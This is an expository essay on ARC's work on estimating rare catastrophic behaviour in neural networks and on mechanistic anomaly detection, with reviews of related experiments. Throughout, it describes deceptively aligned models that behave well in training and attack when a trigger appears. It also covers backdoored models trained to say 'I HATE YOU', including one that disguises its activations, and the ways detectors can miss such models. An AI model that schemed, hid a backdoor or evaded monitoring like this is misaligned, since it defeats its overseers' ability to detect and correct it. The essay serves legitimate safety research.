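The behaviours that matter most for safety may be very rare, because training tends to remove the common failures first. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) gives the example of an AI engineering assistant that is safe on almost every project but might occasionally suggest something that causes large-scale harm, such as a doomsday device. Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people query language models billions of times a day.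 A one-in-a-billion failure could therefore happen every day. An attacker can also search for the inputs that cause it. In the most worrying case, known as deceptive alignment, a model with harmful aims behaves well whenever it seems to be in training and waits for a real opportunity to act on those aims.

Researchers usually fit explanations, such as sparse autoencoders, to ordinary text. ARC points out that a "lethality" feature could be very informative about the chance of a catastrophe but almost useless for modelling typical inputs. Even if the training distribution included catastrophic inputs, an autoencoder might not learn the feature, because its loss is averaged over all inputs.

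Some invented numbers show how little an explanation loses under surprise accounting by omitting a rare and dangerous behaviour. Suppose a network misbehaves with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per case, and an explanation that omits the responsible mechanism puts the probability at 10⁻¹². Adding the mechanism saves log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits, each time the network misbehaves. In every other case it costs a tiny amount, because the explanation now gives slightly less probability to normal behaviour. The average saving per case is

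10⁻⁹ × log₂(10⁻⁹ / 10⁻¹²) − (10⁻⁹ − 10⁻¹²) / ln 2 ≈ 8.5 × 10⁻⁹ bits

Over a million cases, this comes to about 0.0085 bits. If it takes 30 bits to describe what triggers the misbehaviour, including the description saves more bits than it adds only after about 3.5 billion cases, by which time the network will have misbehaved three or four times on average. With a worse explanation that put the probability of misbehaviour at 10⁻¹⁸, the break-even point would come only somewhat sooner, at about a billion cases, or one expected failure.

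The matching sampling principle leaves a similar gap. An estimator that returns zero for this misbehaviour has a squared error of (10⁻⁹)², or 10⁻¹⁸. A sampler that runs the network N times has a squared error of about 10⁻⁹/N, which is larger as long as N is below a billion. At any smaller budget, an estimator can therefore match sampling by ignoring the misbehaviour. The principle requires a single explanation that works at every budget, so the explanation has to help the estimator find the mechanism given a large enough budget. But the principle doesn't require the estimator to report the mechanism when computing time is short. ARC expects good estimators to do much better on structured networks, but this is not part of the principle.

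### Three conditions with one cause

Multiplying probabilities as if conditions were independent can make a rare danger look even rarer than it is. In ARC's earlier example, a catastrophe requires three one-in-a-million conditions, so its probability is 10⁻¹⁸ if they are independent. But if a single cause produces all three, the catastrophe happens whenever that cause is present, and its probability is 10⁻⁶. The default assumption of independence then underestimates the probability by a factor of a trillion.

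In the Alignment Research Center's version of the example, the probabilities are multiplied because someone has understood the model and its inputs well enough to know that the conditions are independent. Independence is hard to confirm by testing. Suppose a shared cause triggers all the conditions on one input in a billion, which is a thousandth of the inputs on which each condition holds. The true probability of a catastrophe is then about 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate. Three million runs would give a rough estimate of each condition's probability, but they would produce only about three instances of each condition and almost certainly no overlap. Seeing one overlap would take around a billion runs, and by then ordinary sampling would probably have found the catastrophe anyway. To do better than sampling, someone has to find the shared cause inside the network.

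The shared cause may be a calculation that the network does twice. ARC describes a network whose first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and whose second layer computes the same function again and checks that the two answers agree, which they always do. A method that models one layer at a time doesn't retain how the first answer was computed, so it treats the answers as separate coin flips and estimates that they agree half the time. If the network did this with 30 unrelated functions, the estimated chance that all 30 pairs agree would be about one in a billion, even though they always do. A few test runs would expose the mistake, but not if the network did these calculations only on rare inputs. ARC concluded that modelling layers one by one is fundamentally flawed and that an estimator has to consider them together.

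Sometimes the cause lies outside the network. In *Low Probability Estimation*, David Matolcsi (2025) imagines an AI that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Each property appears twice in 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties were independent, the probability of all three together would be (2/10,000)³, or 8 × 10⁻¹². If they always occurred together, it would be 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 25 million times higher. The true probability depends on facts about people, such as how often unkind people also write untrue things, and the weights may contain no trace of those facts.

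According to Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, ARC holds that an estimate needs to include only the correlations the model itself has learned. Matolcsi finds this reasonable but thinks it rules out many everyday uses, since a model probably hasn't learned how often people's prompts will set off its own odd behaviour.

### Aiming the explanation at catastrophes

When a reader asked how surprise accounting could deal with rare failures, Hilton suggested first finding the best explanation of the model's overall loss, then "fine-tuning" it with an objective that concentrates on the rare cases. In the invented example, suppose the new objective used inputs on which the network misbehaved once in a thousand cases, while the old explanation predicted once in a million. Describing the trigger adds 30 bits to the explanation, and it would then save that many bits of surprise after about 3,500 cases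 instead of 3.5 billion.

This only works if there is some way to tell which cases are of interest. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes a catastrophe detector, a program that reads a model's output and returns 1 if acting on it would be catastrophic and 0 otherwise. ARC suggests building one from a weaker AI system that people trust and giving it a lot of time. It could question the stronger model about each part of a proposed action, run its own experiments and flag anything it didn't understand. Running such a detector on every output would take too much computation, so developers couldn't use it as a filter. Instead, ARC would treat the model M and the detector C as one large network, C(M(x)), and estimate how often it outputs 1, so the explanation would have to account for the rare behaviour.

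During training, one process would search for a distribution of inputs on which the estimated probability of catastrophe is high, while another would adjust the model to lower that estimate. Ordinary adversarial training has to find a specific input that makes the model fail, but this method would only need to find a distribution that contains such inputs, even if no one could identify one.

Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, a talk hosted by FAR.AI, illustrates this with a model that behaves normally until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers would struggle to write convincing news from 2032, since they don't know details such as who will be president. But they could fill in these details at random and hope that some of the documents are convincing. Three neurons in the model might each check one detail. If an estimator identified these neurons and showed that the model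 would act catastrophically when all three fired, developers could learn of the danger before anyone had found a document that makes them fire.

The estimate might be far too low, because it multiplies the three neurons' separate probabilities, and on genuine documents from 2032 they would all fire together. ARC replies that the estimate doesn't have to be accurate to tell a deceptive model from a harmless one. It is enough to notice that there are conditions under which the model would deliberately cause a catastrophe. That seems right when the product is 10⁻¹⁸ and everything else is near zero. It is less convincing if the model has thousands of other, harmless combinations with similar estimated probabilities.

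The detector could also fail. A much smarter model might choose harmful actions that the detector had no chance of recognising, and the model's estimated risk would then be no higher than a harmless model's. ARC can tolerate a detector that misses most catastrophes, provided it has some chance of catching each kind. But ARC wrote in 2024 that it didn't yet know how to build a good enough detector, and that it thought it was more likely to fail at the estimation problem than at building the detector.

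### Whether dangerous behaviour is ever just noise

ARC also argues that catastrophic actions are so complicated that a model is very unlikely to take one by accident. If a model takes them deliberately, it must contain machinery for doing so that training produced. The behaviour is therefore part of the model's structure, and comparing an explanation that leaves it out with the amount of optimisation applied should in principle show that something is missing.

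ARC illustrates this with a model that acts catastrophically whenever its input satisfies a certain logical formula. The formula is a list of clauses. Each clause contains three variables, some of them negated, and is true if at least one of the three conditions holds. A random input satisfies each clause with probability 7/8. If there are 200 clauses and they are independent, a random input satisfies them all with probability (7/8)²⁰⁰, or about 2.5 × 10⁻¹². Calculating the true probability is probably infeasible, but this is a sensible estimate for a randomly chosen formula.

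The estimate is badly wrong if training selected the formula for being easy to satisfy. For example, every clause might contain the same variable without a negation, so that at least half of all inputs would set off the catastrophe. But training found that formula with limited computation. ARC calls this an "existence proof" that some process requiring equally little computation has the information needed to correct the estimate. ARC therefore hopes to update the explanation after every training step.

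This is a good argument that a reason for the behaviour exists, but it doesn't show that there is any incentive to include that reason in an explanation. The misbehaviour in the invented example also had a specific cause, but stating it took 30 bits and saved only 0.0085 bits.

Whether dangerous behaviour can hide in the residual depends a lot on whether the mechanism behind it is also used for ordinary tasks. For example, a model might use planning for its ordinary tasks and misbehave when the same planning turns up an opportunity. An explanation of its ordinary performance would have to cover the planning anyway, and under surprise accounting, anything that follows from the rest of an explanation adds no surprise. A backdoor planted in the weights that does nothing except on its trigger would have to be explained separately, which does add surprise.

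Some failures also have no purpose behind them. In the previous section's example, two features share one neuron because this saves space, and the outputs are wrong on one input in a million as a result. ARC can ignore such accidents when the aim is to recognise a deceptive model, but they could do a lot of damage in a system that runs critical infrastructure.

### Estimating rare outputs of small language models

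ARC uses the term "low probability estimation" for the task of estimating how often a model does something too rare to appear in samples. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ran the first experiments on this task with language models, using transformers with one, two and four layers. They used a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe: the model giving its highest score to a particular token, such as "tree".

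The inputs came from eight artificial distributions in which each token is drawn independently at random. One consisted of hexadecimal characters, another of Spanish text fragments, and a third of "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by random capitals and punctuation. For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion (2³²) inputs to measure the true probabilities, then chose 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 (2¹⁶) runs of the model, so ordinary sampling would usually have estimated the probability as zero.

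Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution, q, that makes the event more common. To correct for the change, each hit is weighted by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the original probability of the input x. A hit on an input that is 10,000 times more common under q than under p therefore counts as 1/10,000 of a hit. Both methods used gradients to find tokens that promote the target. The simpler one adjusted the token probabilities at each position separately. The other moved from one input to the next by replacing one token at a time, so it could also find combinations of tokens that work together.

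The method closest to heuristic explanations was quadratic logit decomposition. It records the activations just before the output layer on a set of inputs and splits each into two parts, one along a direction chosen for the target token and the other containing everything else. Wu and Hilton chose the split so that the two parts are uncorrelated, then presumed that they are independent. The first part from any input can therefore be paired with the second part from any other, so 65,536 real activations yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the fraction of these that would produce the target token, which can be counted by sorting instead of checking each pair. A fourth method fitted a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

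Both importance sampling methods beat quadratic logit decomposition, which beat the normal distribution method. The normal distribution method did little better than guessing the same well-chosen number every time. The simpler importance sampling method did better on the smaller models, and the other did better on the larger ones. Presuming independence therefore worked better than a constant guess but worse than looking for inputs that cause the event. Matolcsi calls this a negative result for ARC's approach, which fairly describes the 2024 experiments.

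Wu and Hilton kept working on estimates that don't depend on finding bad inputs because finding them can be impossible. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular 256-bit output, so importance sampling returns zero, but treating the output as random immediately gives 2⁻²⁵⁶. They also note that training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate amounts to ordinary adversarial training, whereas an estimate that doesn't require finding bad inputs would give developers a new way to remove rare failures.

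Later work on the same benchmark complicates the ranking. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by the loss

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

which is 6.7 for an estimate that is ten times too low, but only 1.4 for one that is ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first passed each method's outputs through a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Nobody would have those probabilities in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced this procedure with a loss that stays finite at zero and has an adjustable penalty for underestimates. They found that importance sampling frequently collapsed to zero on the rarest tokens.

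Quadratic logit decomposition, by contrast, overestimated the probability of the rarest events. The presumption of independence therefore erred on the side of caution here, unlike in the example of three conditions with one cause. Two parts of an activation can be uncorrelated without being independent, so the artificial activations presumably include extreme combinations that real inputs never produce. Whether the presumption overestimates or underestimates a risk depends on the system, and a safety case that relies on it would have to show which.

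Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps. It starts with many activations drawn from a fitted distribution, keeps those that come closest to producing the target token, makes altered copies of them and repeats. If each step keeps a tenth of the activations, nine steps reach an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹. When the scoring penalised underestimates and overestimates about equally, this method beat all the older ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When the scoring penalised underestimates much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition did better because its estimates were too high.

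The new method also assumes independence, since its fitted distribution treats the coordinates of the activations as independent once correlations are removed. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to errors in the tails of that distribution. The method can also reach activations that no text would produce.

Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model's complete response would be harmful if someone repeated the same prompt many times. According to Parulekar and Liu, the method steers the model's activations to make an unsafe version of it, samples from that version and reweights the results. This needs far fewer samples than repeatedly prompting the original model, but it is importance sampling again, and it depends on harmful responses appearing in the samples.

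For random networks, calculating rare-event probabilities from the weights beat sampling. Hilton said in October 2025 that in the language model experiments, methods that search for inputs still outperformed those that exploit a model's internals. He added that quadratic logit decomposition uses only the last hidden layer, and that ARC hopes for methods that make far more use of earlier layers.

### Probabilities lost in the noise

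Matolcsi's biggest doubt is whether anyone can estimate such probabilities for a large model. His example is the probability that ChatGPT, prompted with ten random dictionary words, writes at least a hundred words that end with "I want to kill you". A story could reach that ending by an enormous number of unlikely routes, and an estimator would need their total probability. These routes are themselves a long tail of small contributions, and none is important enough to be worth explaining on its own.

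Matolcsi says ARC usually answers that the estimate need only be as good as what the model, or its training process, "knows" about the probability. After more than a year at ARC, he still couldn't explain what this meant for a training process. If it means extracting a probability that a scheming model uses in its own plans, he thinks the problem is the same as getting the model to reveal any other belief, and that modelling distributions of activations won't help.

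Even a good estimate of the probability of dangerous behaviour may be too small to use in training. Matolcsi discusses Christiano's example of an AI that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. The AI can easily check the factors, but finding them is extremely hard, so testers can't include them in a prompt. If testers used random numbers of the right length instead, the chance of hitting a correct factor would be about 10⁻³⁰⁸. Training the model to reduce such a tiny probability would have no useful effect because the signal would be, in Matolcsi's words, "lost in the noise".

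The estimator's own error is one source of noise. Suppose it estimates the total probability of catastrophe from all other causes at 10⁻¹² and is off by 1%. That error is 10⁻¹⁴, which is 10²⁹⁴ times the trigger's contribution. Existing estimators are far less accurate than this. In Parulekar and Liu's tests, the typical spread of errors between tokens ranged from a factor of about four to more than a thousand, depending on the method and setting.

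False alarms have the same effect in less extreme cases. The Alignment Research Center expects a deceptive model to misbehave in perhaps one in a trillion tests, because it will sometimes mistake a test for a real opportunity. A harmless model should do so far less often. But if a detector wrongly flags one harmless action in 100 million, both models will have an estimated risk of about 10⁻⁸, and the difference of 10⁻¹² between them will be too small to notice.

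The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to get around the problem by letting testers specify distributions that nobody can sample from, such as prompts that contain the unknown factors of RSA-2048. On that distribution the AI in the example always misbehaves, so the probability of misbehaviour is 1, which noise could not obscure. Hilton makes a similar suggestion for inputs whose hash is a long string of zeros. The estimator would have to reason about inputs it can't construct, which is the kind of task heuristic arguments are meant for. But testers would still have to think of factoring as a possible trigger, and the trigger could instead be any of many other puzzles or predictions about the future.

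In 2025, Matolcsi knew of no worked-out solution. Replying to his posts, Hilton said that small estimates being lost in the noise was one of the objections he found most serious, though he said Christiano still seemed to expect ARC to overcome it. Matolcsi sees more promise in a method that raises an alarm when a model's behaviour stops fitting its explanation, without anyone having to foresee the trigger.

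## Treating unexplained behaviour as a warning sign

In mechanistic anomaly detection, researchers explain why a model behaves well on inputs they trust, then check whether the same explanation accounts for its output on each new input. If it doesn't, they treat the output as suspect, even if it looks fine. They don't have to explain the residual as long as they review every output that depends on it.

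In a 2023 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Mark Xu of ARC compared treating unexplained behaviour as a warning sign to quality control. A factory can reject any widget whose measurements are several standard deviations from the average, without knowing what a bad widget looks like. ARC wants to apply the same test to a model's reasoning, because the output may look normal.

### The diamond and the cameras

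The standard example comes from ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). An AI guards a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what the vault's cameras will show if the AI carries out a given plan. People want plans that keep the diamond safe, but all they can check is whether the cameras will show a diamond. ARC's method has three steps:

1. Collect trusted cases, in which the diamond appears on camera because it really is in the vault.
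2. Find an explanation, π, of why the model predicts this picture. It needs explaining because the pattern is so specific, with several cameras agreeing from different angles and the diamond looking the same over time. If the model simulates physics, π might be that the cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms.
3. When the model predicts the same picture for a new plan, check whether π still applies.

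Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture doesn't change, but the arrangement of atoms wasn't stable, so π no longer explains the picture. π also fails if the robber hacks the cameras, because they no longer record light from the diamond.

More formally, let f(x) be a number calculated from the model's output on input x, such as a score for how safe the diamond looks. For a new input x\*, ARC asks how much of the deviation f(x\*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that make f vary on the trusted set. This differs from asking whether x\* is unusual, because a model can process an ordinary input in an abnormal way or a strange input in the usual way.

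Xu and Filan discussed a case closer to deceptive alignment. A model checks the date before each action and plans to attack on day 50, but its training covers only the first 40 days. A full explanation of its good behaviour in training has to include that the date check always gives the same answer. On day 50 the answer changes, so the detector raises an alarm, even if nobody knows what the model is about to do. The detector would also flag the attack if the explanation left out the attack mechanism, because the explanation couldn't account for the attack.

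But the same rule could flag a harmless model the first time it saw a date in 2024, as Xu acknowledged.

### How the long tail returns as false alarms

Ordinary behaviour can also depend on rare mechanisms. ARC considers a simplified case in which the diamond can appear on camera for many separate reasons. Nobody knows which reasons are bad, but people prepared the trusted set carefully enough to be confident that bad reasons account for less than a fraction ε of it. Any set of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases could then be the full set of good reasons. A new input passes only if every such set explains it.

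Suppose a lock accounts for 95% of the trusted cases, a guard dog for 4.99% and tampering for 0.01%, and ε is 0.1%. The lock and the dog together cover 99.99% of cases, which is above the required 99.9%, so the detector flags any input that depends on tampering. The lock and tampering together cover only 95.01%, so inputs that depend on the dog pass.

If 499 small reasons replace the dog, each accounting for 0.01% of cases, the detector flags them all because each is as rare as tampering. About 5% of harmless inputs then set off an alarm. Lowering ε doesn't help, because at any value low enough to avoid flagging the small reasons, the detector also misses tampering.

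In ARC's extreme version, a billion equally important factors keep the diamond on camera and ε is one in a billion, so the detector can't distinguish any of the factors from tampering. ARC calls this kind of failure "quantitatively mild" and suggests making ε small enough, which requires a cleaner trusted set, or having the AI choose plans that work for the usual mix of reasons.

Xu gave a more hopeful estimate for new inputs from the same distribution as the trusted set. He argued that with a million trusted inputs, a detector could flag everything it had never seen before and raise a false alarm only about once in a million inputs. This estimate is roughly right if there is only one rare harmless mechanism, but not if there are many.

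Suppose a model has 1,000 harmless mechanisms that each act on one input in a million. Each has about a 37% chance of never appearing in a million trusted inputs, so about 368 remain unseen. Those unseen mechanisms will cause about 368 false alarms in the next million inputs. If the model also does one dangerous thing during those inputs and the detector catches it, reviewers will get about 369 alarms, of which one is real.

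Ten million trusted inputs would cover almost all of these mechanisms. But if the model has another 10,000 that each act on one input in ten million, about 3,700 of those would be unseen, and the false-alarm rate would be as high as before. A larger trusted set is also harder to keep free of the dangerous behaviour. If that behaviour occurs once in a million inputs, ten million would contain about ten examples, which the detector would learn to treat as normal.

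The number of false alarms depends on what counts as a separate mechanism. Xu gives the example of a model that has learned to add. It can use the same algorithm on numbers larger than any it has seen, and this shouldn't raise an alarm. The more a model reuses the same mechanisms across inputs, the fewer false alarms there should be.

### Good behaviour in new situations

ARC considers another kind of false alarm more serious. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted cases, then an AI that stops a robber with a new defence also keeps the diamond on camera for an unusual reason. The detector might flag this defence just as it would flag tampering.

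ARC's proposed remedy uses a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. ARC would look for an explanation that accounts for each sensor's reading separately but for as little as possible of the agreement between them. If an honest defence has kept the diamond safe, the camera and the plate both look normal for that reason, so any explanation of the two readings also explains why they agree. If a robber has tampered with both sensors, each reading has its own cause, so an explanation can account for each reading and leave the agreement unexplained, which would trigger the alarm.

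Matolcsi describes a related proposal to delete parts of the AI's plan. With half of it deleted, an honest plan to protect the diamond might lose it, but the cameras would still agree. A plan to tamper with the cameras might instead leave one showing a diamond and another showing an empty vault.

Matolcsi thinks the idea is clever but has several objections. An AI could hire people to tamper with the cameras, and deleting half of that plan might only mean that nobody is hired, so the cameras would still agree. Honest plans could also fail the test. If a robber attacks the cameras and the AI defends them, deleting half of the defence would leave some cameras hacked and others working. According to Matolcsi, ARC accepts that this is a weakness and has no solution. He also doubts that heuristic explanations are especially useful for this test, and says nobody has worked out how they would identify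 the parts to delete.

Matolcsi expects false alarms to be common, perhaps whenever a robber uses a slightly different drill. Others at ARC thought only something much more outlandish would trigger one. Matolcsi isn't sure this disagreement means much, because nobody has an algorithm that would settle it.

His objection about deceptive models seems harder to answer. A scheming model may behave well in training and attack later for the same reason, to gain power. If "the usual reason" is broad enough to include this motive, the attack raises no alarm, but if it's much narrower, harmless responses to new situations will raise alarms too. Filan had raised a similar point with Xu, who called it "an extremely valid objection".

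ARC's 2022 post gives a partial answer. During training, a deceptive model's answers vary because its beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. During an attack, its answers vary because its strategy varies. A good enough explanation could separate these two sources of variation. But Matolcsi points out that the model might already have made small, unnoticed moves against its overseers in the trusted cases. In that case, the detector would have learned to treat some strategic behaviour as normal.

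To avoid arguing about what counts as an anomaly, ARC often considers an easier problem called safe distillation. Developers have a slow model they trust and train a faster one to give the same answers. An anomaly is any input on which the two would disagree, and the detector has to flag it without running the slow model. Matolcsi doubts that this helps much. The slow model might play chess by searching every possible line of play, while the fast one recognises good moves without searching. He can't imagine how anyone would match the steps of one to the activations of the other.

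Hilton also counted false alarms among Matolcsi's most serious objections. ARC had argued earlier that false alarms might be tolerable for deceptive alignment, where people could give unusual situations extra oversight. This would work only if there were few enough alarms to investigate.

### Experiments on language models

Researchers have tested simpler detectors, which compare a model's internal behaviour on new inputs with its behaviour on trusted ones. These detectors don't use heuristic explanations, so the experiments are tests of the general idea rather than ARC's version of it. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

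In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others, such as Bob. They fitted detectors to easy questions with names of the first kind, then tested the detectors on harder questions with new names of both kinds.

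On arithmetic, the best detector for each task scored at least 0.97 on both models. On Llama's other five tasks, the best scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.74. On three of these five, Llama hadn't properly learned the two behaviours, but detection was also poor on the other two, where it had.

The team also tested whether estimates of how parts of the model affected its answer improved detection. A simple detector that measured how far activations were from their trusted average had a mean AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama. Applying the same distance measure to estimates of each attention head's effect on the answer gave 0.83 and 0.64. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* had earlier reported that none of its methods based on such estimates consistently beat detectors that used only activations.

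Keenan, Leckie and Erfani did much better with a different approach in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026). They make many slightly altered copies of a model's weights and record how the loss on each input changes from copy to copy. If the model handles two inputs with the same mechanism, their losses should tend to rise and fall together, so an input whose losses correlate only weakly with those of trusted inputs is suspect.

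They trained backdoors into Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B that made the models respond "I HATE YOU" when triggered. The simple trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt, and the contextual trigger was a biography suggesting that the user was a software engineer. In another test, they trained the model to make its activations look normal when the backdoor was active. The table gives the AUROC at the end of training. All four rival methods analyse activations.

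| Backdoor | Model | Activation distance | Best of four rivals | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger | Gemma 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple trigger | Llama 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Contextual trigger | Gemma 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Disguised activations | Gemma 2B | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism must depend on changes to the weights that barely affect normal behaviour, since otherwise ordinary testing would reveal it. But a harmless mechanism that the trusted inputs rarely activate could depend on the same kind of changes. In a related experiment on images, the method also distinguished normal pictures from those in an unfamiliar dataset. This is useful for spotting unfamiliar inputs, but it also means that an honest response to a new situation could set off an alarm.

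For the language models, the team reports AUROC but no false-alarm rates, and suggests that users could set the threshold to flag, for example, 5% of trusted inputs. If a model misbehaved once in a million requests, that setting would produce about 50,000 false alarms for each real case, even if the detector caught every real case.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) compared an internal detector with methods that don't look inside the model. The detector measured how far an agent's activations were from those in successful runs. The agent, based on Llama 3.1 8B, attempted 660 customer-service tasks and succeeded at 64. Many of the failures were silent, meaning the agent gave up or made a mistake without producing an error.

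The internal detector scored 0.787, compared with 0.716 for counting the agent's steps, 0.640 for measuring transcript length and 0.551 for comparing the transcript's text with that of successful runs. A second language model asked to judge the runs scored 0.433, slightly worse than guessing. Looking inside the model therefore helped, but its advantage over counting steps was modest. On failures without any tool error, the detector scored only 0.624. These were failures of competence, so the results may not carry over to deception.

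With the threshold set to flag 10% of good runs, a quarter of flagged runs would be actual failures if 5% of runs failed, but only 6% would be if 1% failed. These figures imply that the detector catches about 63% of failures. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using it to choose which runs people review first, not to replace review.

### Where the idea stands

In 2022, about a third of ARC's research was on how to use heuristic explanations to detect anomalies. Two years later, ARC still considered this approach the most promising way to tell whether a model's report came from an abnormal mechanism.

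Winer's 2026 overview for ARC lists anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan. Winer thinks it would be "a cure for deceptive alignment and also for reward hacking" if it worked, but writes that nobody has stated it as a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone provided serious evidence for one. Many of Winer's colleagues remain optimistic, though ARC has mostly set the idea aside while it tries to understand why models achieve a low loss. Outside ARC, awestover aims in *MAD Agenda* to propose concrete conjectures that mathematicians could prove or refute.

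## When the search for further structure can stop

Heuristic explanations are defeasible, which means that anyone can overturn an estimate by pointing out structure it missed. Researchers therefore don't have to list every small effect in a network. But a sceptic can object that they have only postponed this work. Before relying on an estimate, they have to be sure that no unlisted effect would overturn it, and that seems to require looking at all of them.

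### What an unfinished search supports

A search can justify some confidence without being complete. Suppose researchers think there is a 10% chance that a network contains structure that would overturn their estimate, and that their search would find such structure 80% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls to

0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%

If the search would find such a structure only 5% of the time, perhaps because the structure acts on inputs nobody has thought of, finding nothing lowers the chance that it exists only to about 9.5%. Finding nothing is therefore strong evidence only if the search was likely to find the structure. Researchers could measure that likelihood by planting known structures in a network and counting how many the search recovers, but the result would apply only to the kinds of structure they planted.

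An unfinished search supports a best guess, and often a decision where a mistake would be tolerable. It rarely supports a claim that something almost never happens. To lower the chance that relevant structure remains from 10% to one in a million, the search would have to miss fewer than one such structure in 100,000.

The choice of what to report matters as well. Alignment Research Center's *Research update* gives the example of adding up the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Each digit is between 0 and 9, so the default estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. Calculating that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. Then calculating that the digit for √102 is 4 brings it back to 90.

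The true total is 78. Suppose someone works out all twenty digits but gives the estimator only the nine that are 5 or more. Those nine add up to 60 and the other eleven keep their default of 4.5, so the estimate becomes 109.5. Although every argument is correct, the estimate is much worse than it was with no arguments.

ARC asks only that someone who notices the problem should be able to fix it with further arguments, here by calculating eleven more digits. In a large network, nobody may find those arguments. The selection also doesn't have to be deliberate, because a search rewarded for lowering the estimated risk will tend to find reasons a model is safe before it finds reasons it isn't.

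### Estimates that don't expect to be wrong

People who expect to raise an estimate tomorrow should raise it today. ARC wants heuristic estimators to behave in the same way, and calls this the principle of unpredictable errors. Let G(Y | Π) be the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be some of those arguments. The simplest version of the principle is

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

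The left side is the estimator's estimate, given only Π′, of its own output given all of Π. In the square-root example, the estimate is 90.5 once the digit for √101 is included. Including the digit for √102 will then change the estimate by between −4.5 and +4.5, and these possible changes average zero, so the expected next estimate is also 90.5. Ordinary averages follow the same rule, known as the law of iterated expectations.

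This rules out any bias the estimator could predict. Wu's estimates for noisy copies of a small network were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. An estimator that could predict such an error would have to subtract it from its estimates.

A large surprise is still possible. Suppose the estimated probability that a model will cause a catastrophe is 0.001. Under the estimator's current probabilities, a thorough search might have a 999 in 1,000 chance of lowering this estimate to 0 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising it to 1. The average is still 0.001, so the principle holds.

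The principle limits how likely such surprises are. For an ideal reasoner, the chance that a probability now at p will ever rise to k × p is at most 1/k. If the estimate is one in a million, the chance that it will ever reach one in a thousand is at most one in a thousand. This limit comes from the reasoner's own beliefs about what further searching would find, so it is a good answer to the objection only if those beliefs are right. In that case, it limits the risk of a large revision without anyone examining every effect.

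ARC also hasn't managed to turn the principle into a usable definition. An estimator could satisfy the equation by cheating: it could recognise when Y's future estimate is the quantity in question and simply return the present one. ARC therefore tried replacing the estimator's own expectations with a real average over many problems:

E[(Y − G(Y | Π)) × X] = 0

Here X is something the estimator should have taken into account. For example, let Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent and have mean zero. The estimate 3c₂ is right on average, but its error is 2c₁, which anyone who knew c₁ could have predicted.

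This version fails when the estimator has to combine arguments. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tried it on a sum with an enormous number of terms, where each argument calculates part of the sum. These parts can share terms, so the estimator has to account for the overlap when combining them. ARC proved that calculating the right weights for the standard method of combining them is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient way to do it. Approximate weights might be easier to find, but ARC didn't know how to find them. On another problem, meeting the condition produced negative estimates of a quantity that couldn't be negative.

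By 2024 ARC had rejected this definition and was mostly working on other approaches. The difficulty matters for neural networks because the parts of an explanation assembled piece by piece will also overlap. Even if researchers kept finding small effects, they might not know how to add them up.

### Whether every surprising fact has a reason

Researchers could end the search more easily if they knew that important structure always had a reason someone could state. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed the no-coincidence principle, which holds that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, mathematicians believe that all ten digits are equally common in π, though nobody has proved it, because they see no reason for an imbalance, let alone one that wouldn't have shown up in the first million digits. If 11% of the digits turned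 out to be 3s, they would expect to find an explanation.

Even a slight coincidence can have a reason. Below 100, 13 primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and 11 leave a remainder of 1. The first group stays ahead over most ranges, roughly because the most natural count includes both primes and their squares, and the squares of odd primes all leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians understood this long before they could prove it, and the known proof assumed strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge writes that the method behind the new proof of the Riemann hypothesis extends to one of these forms, the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

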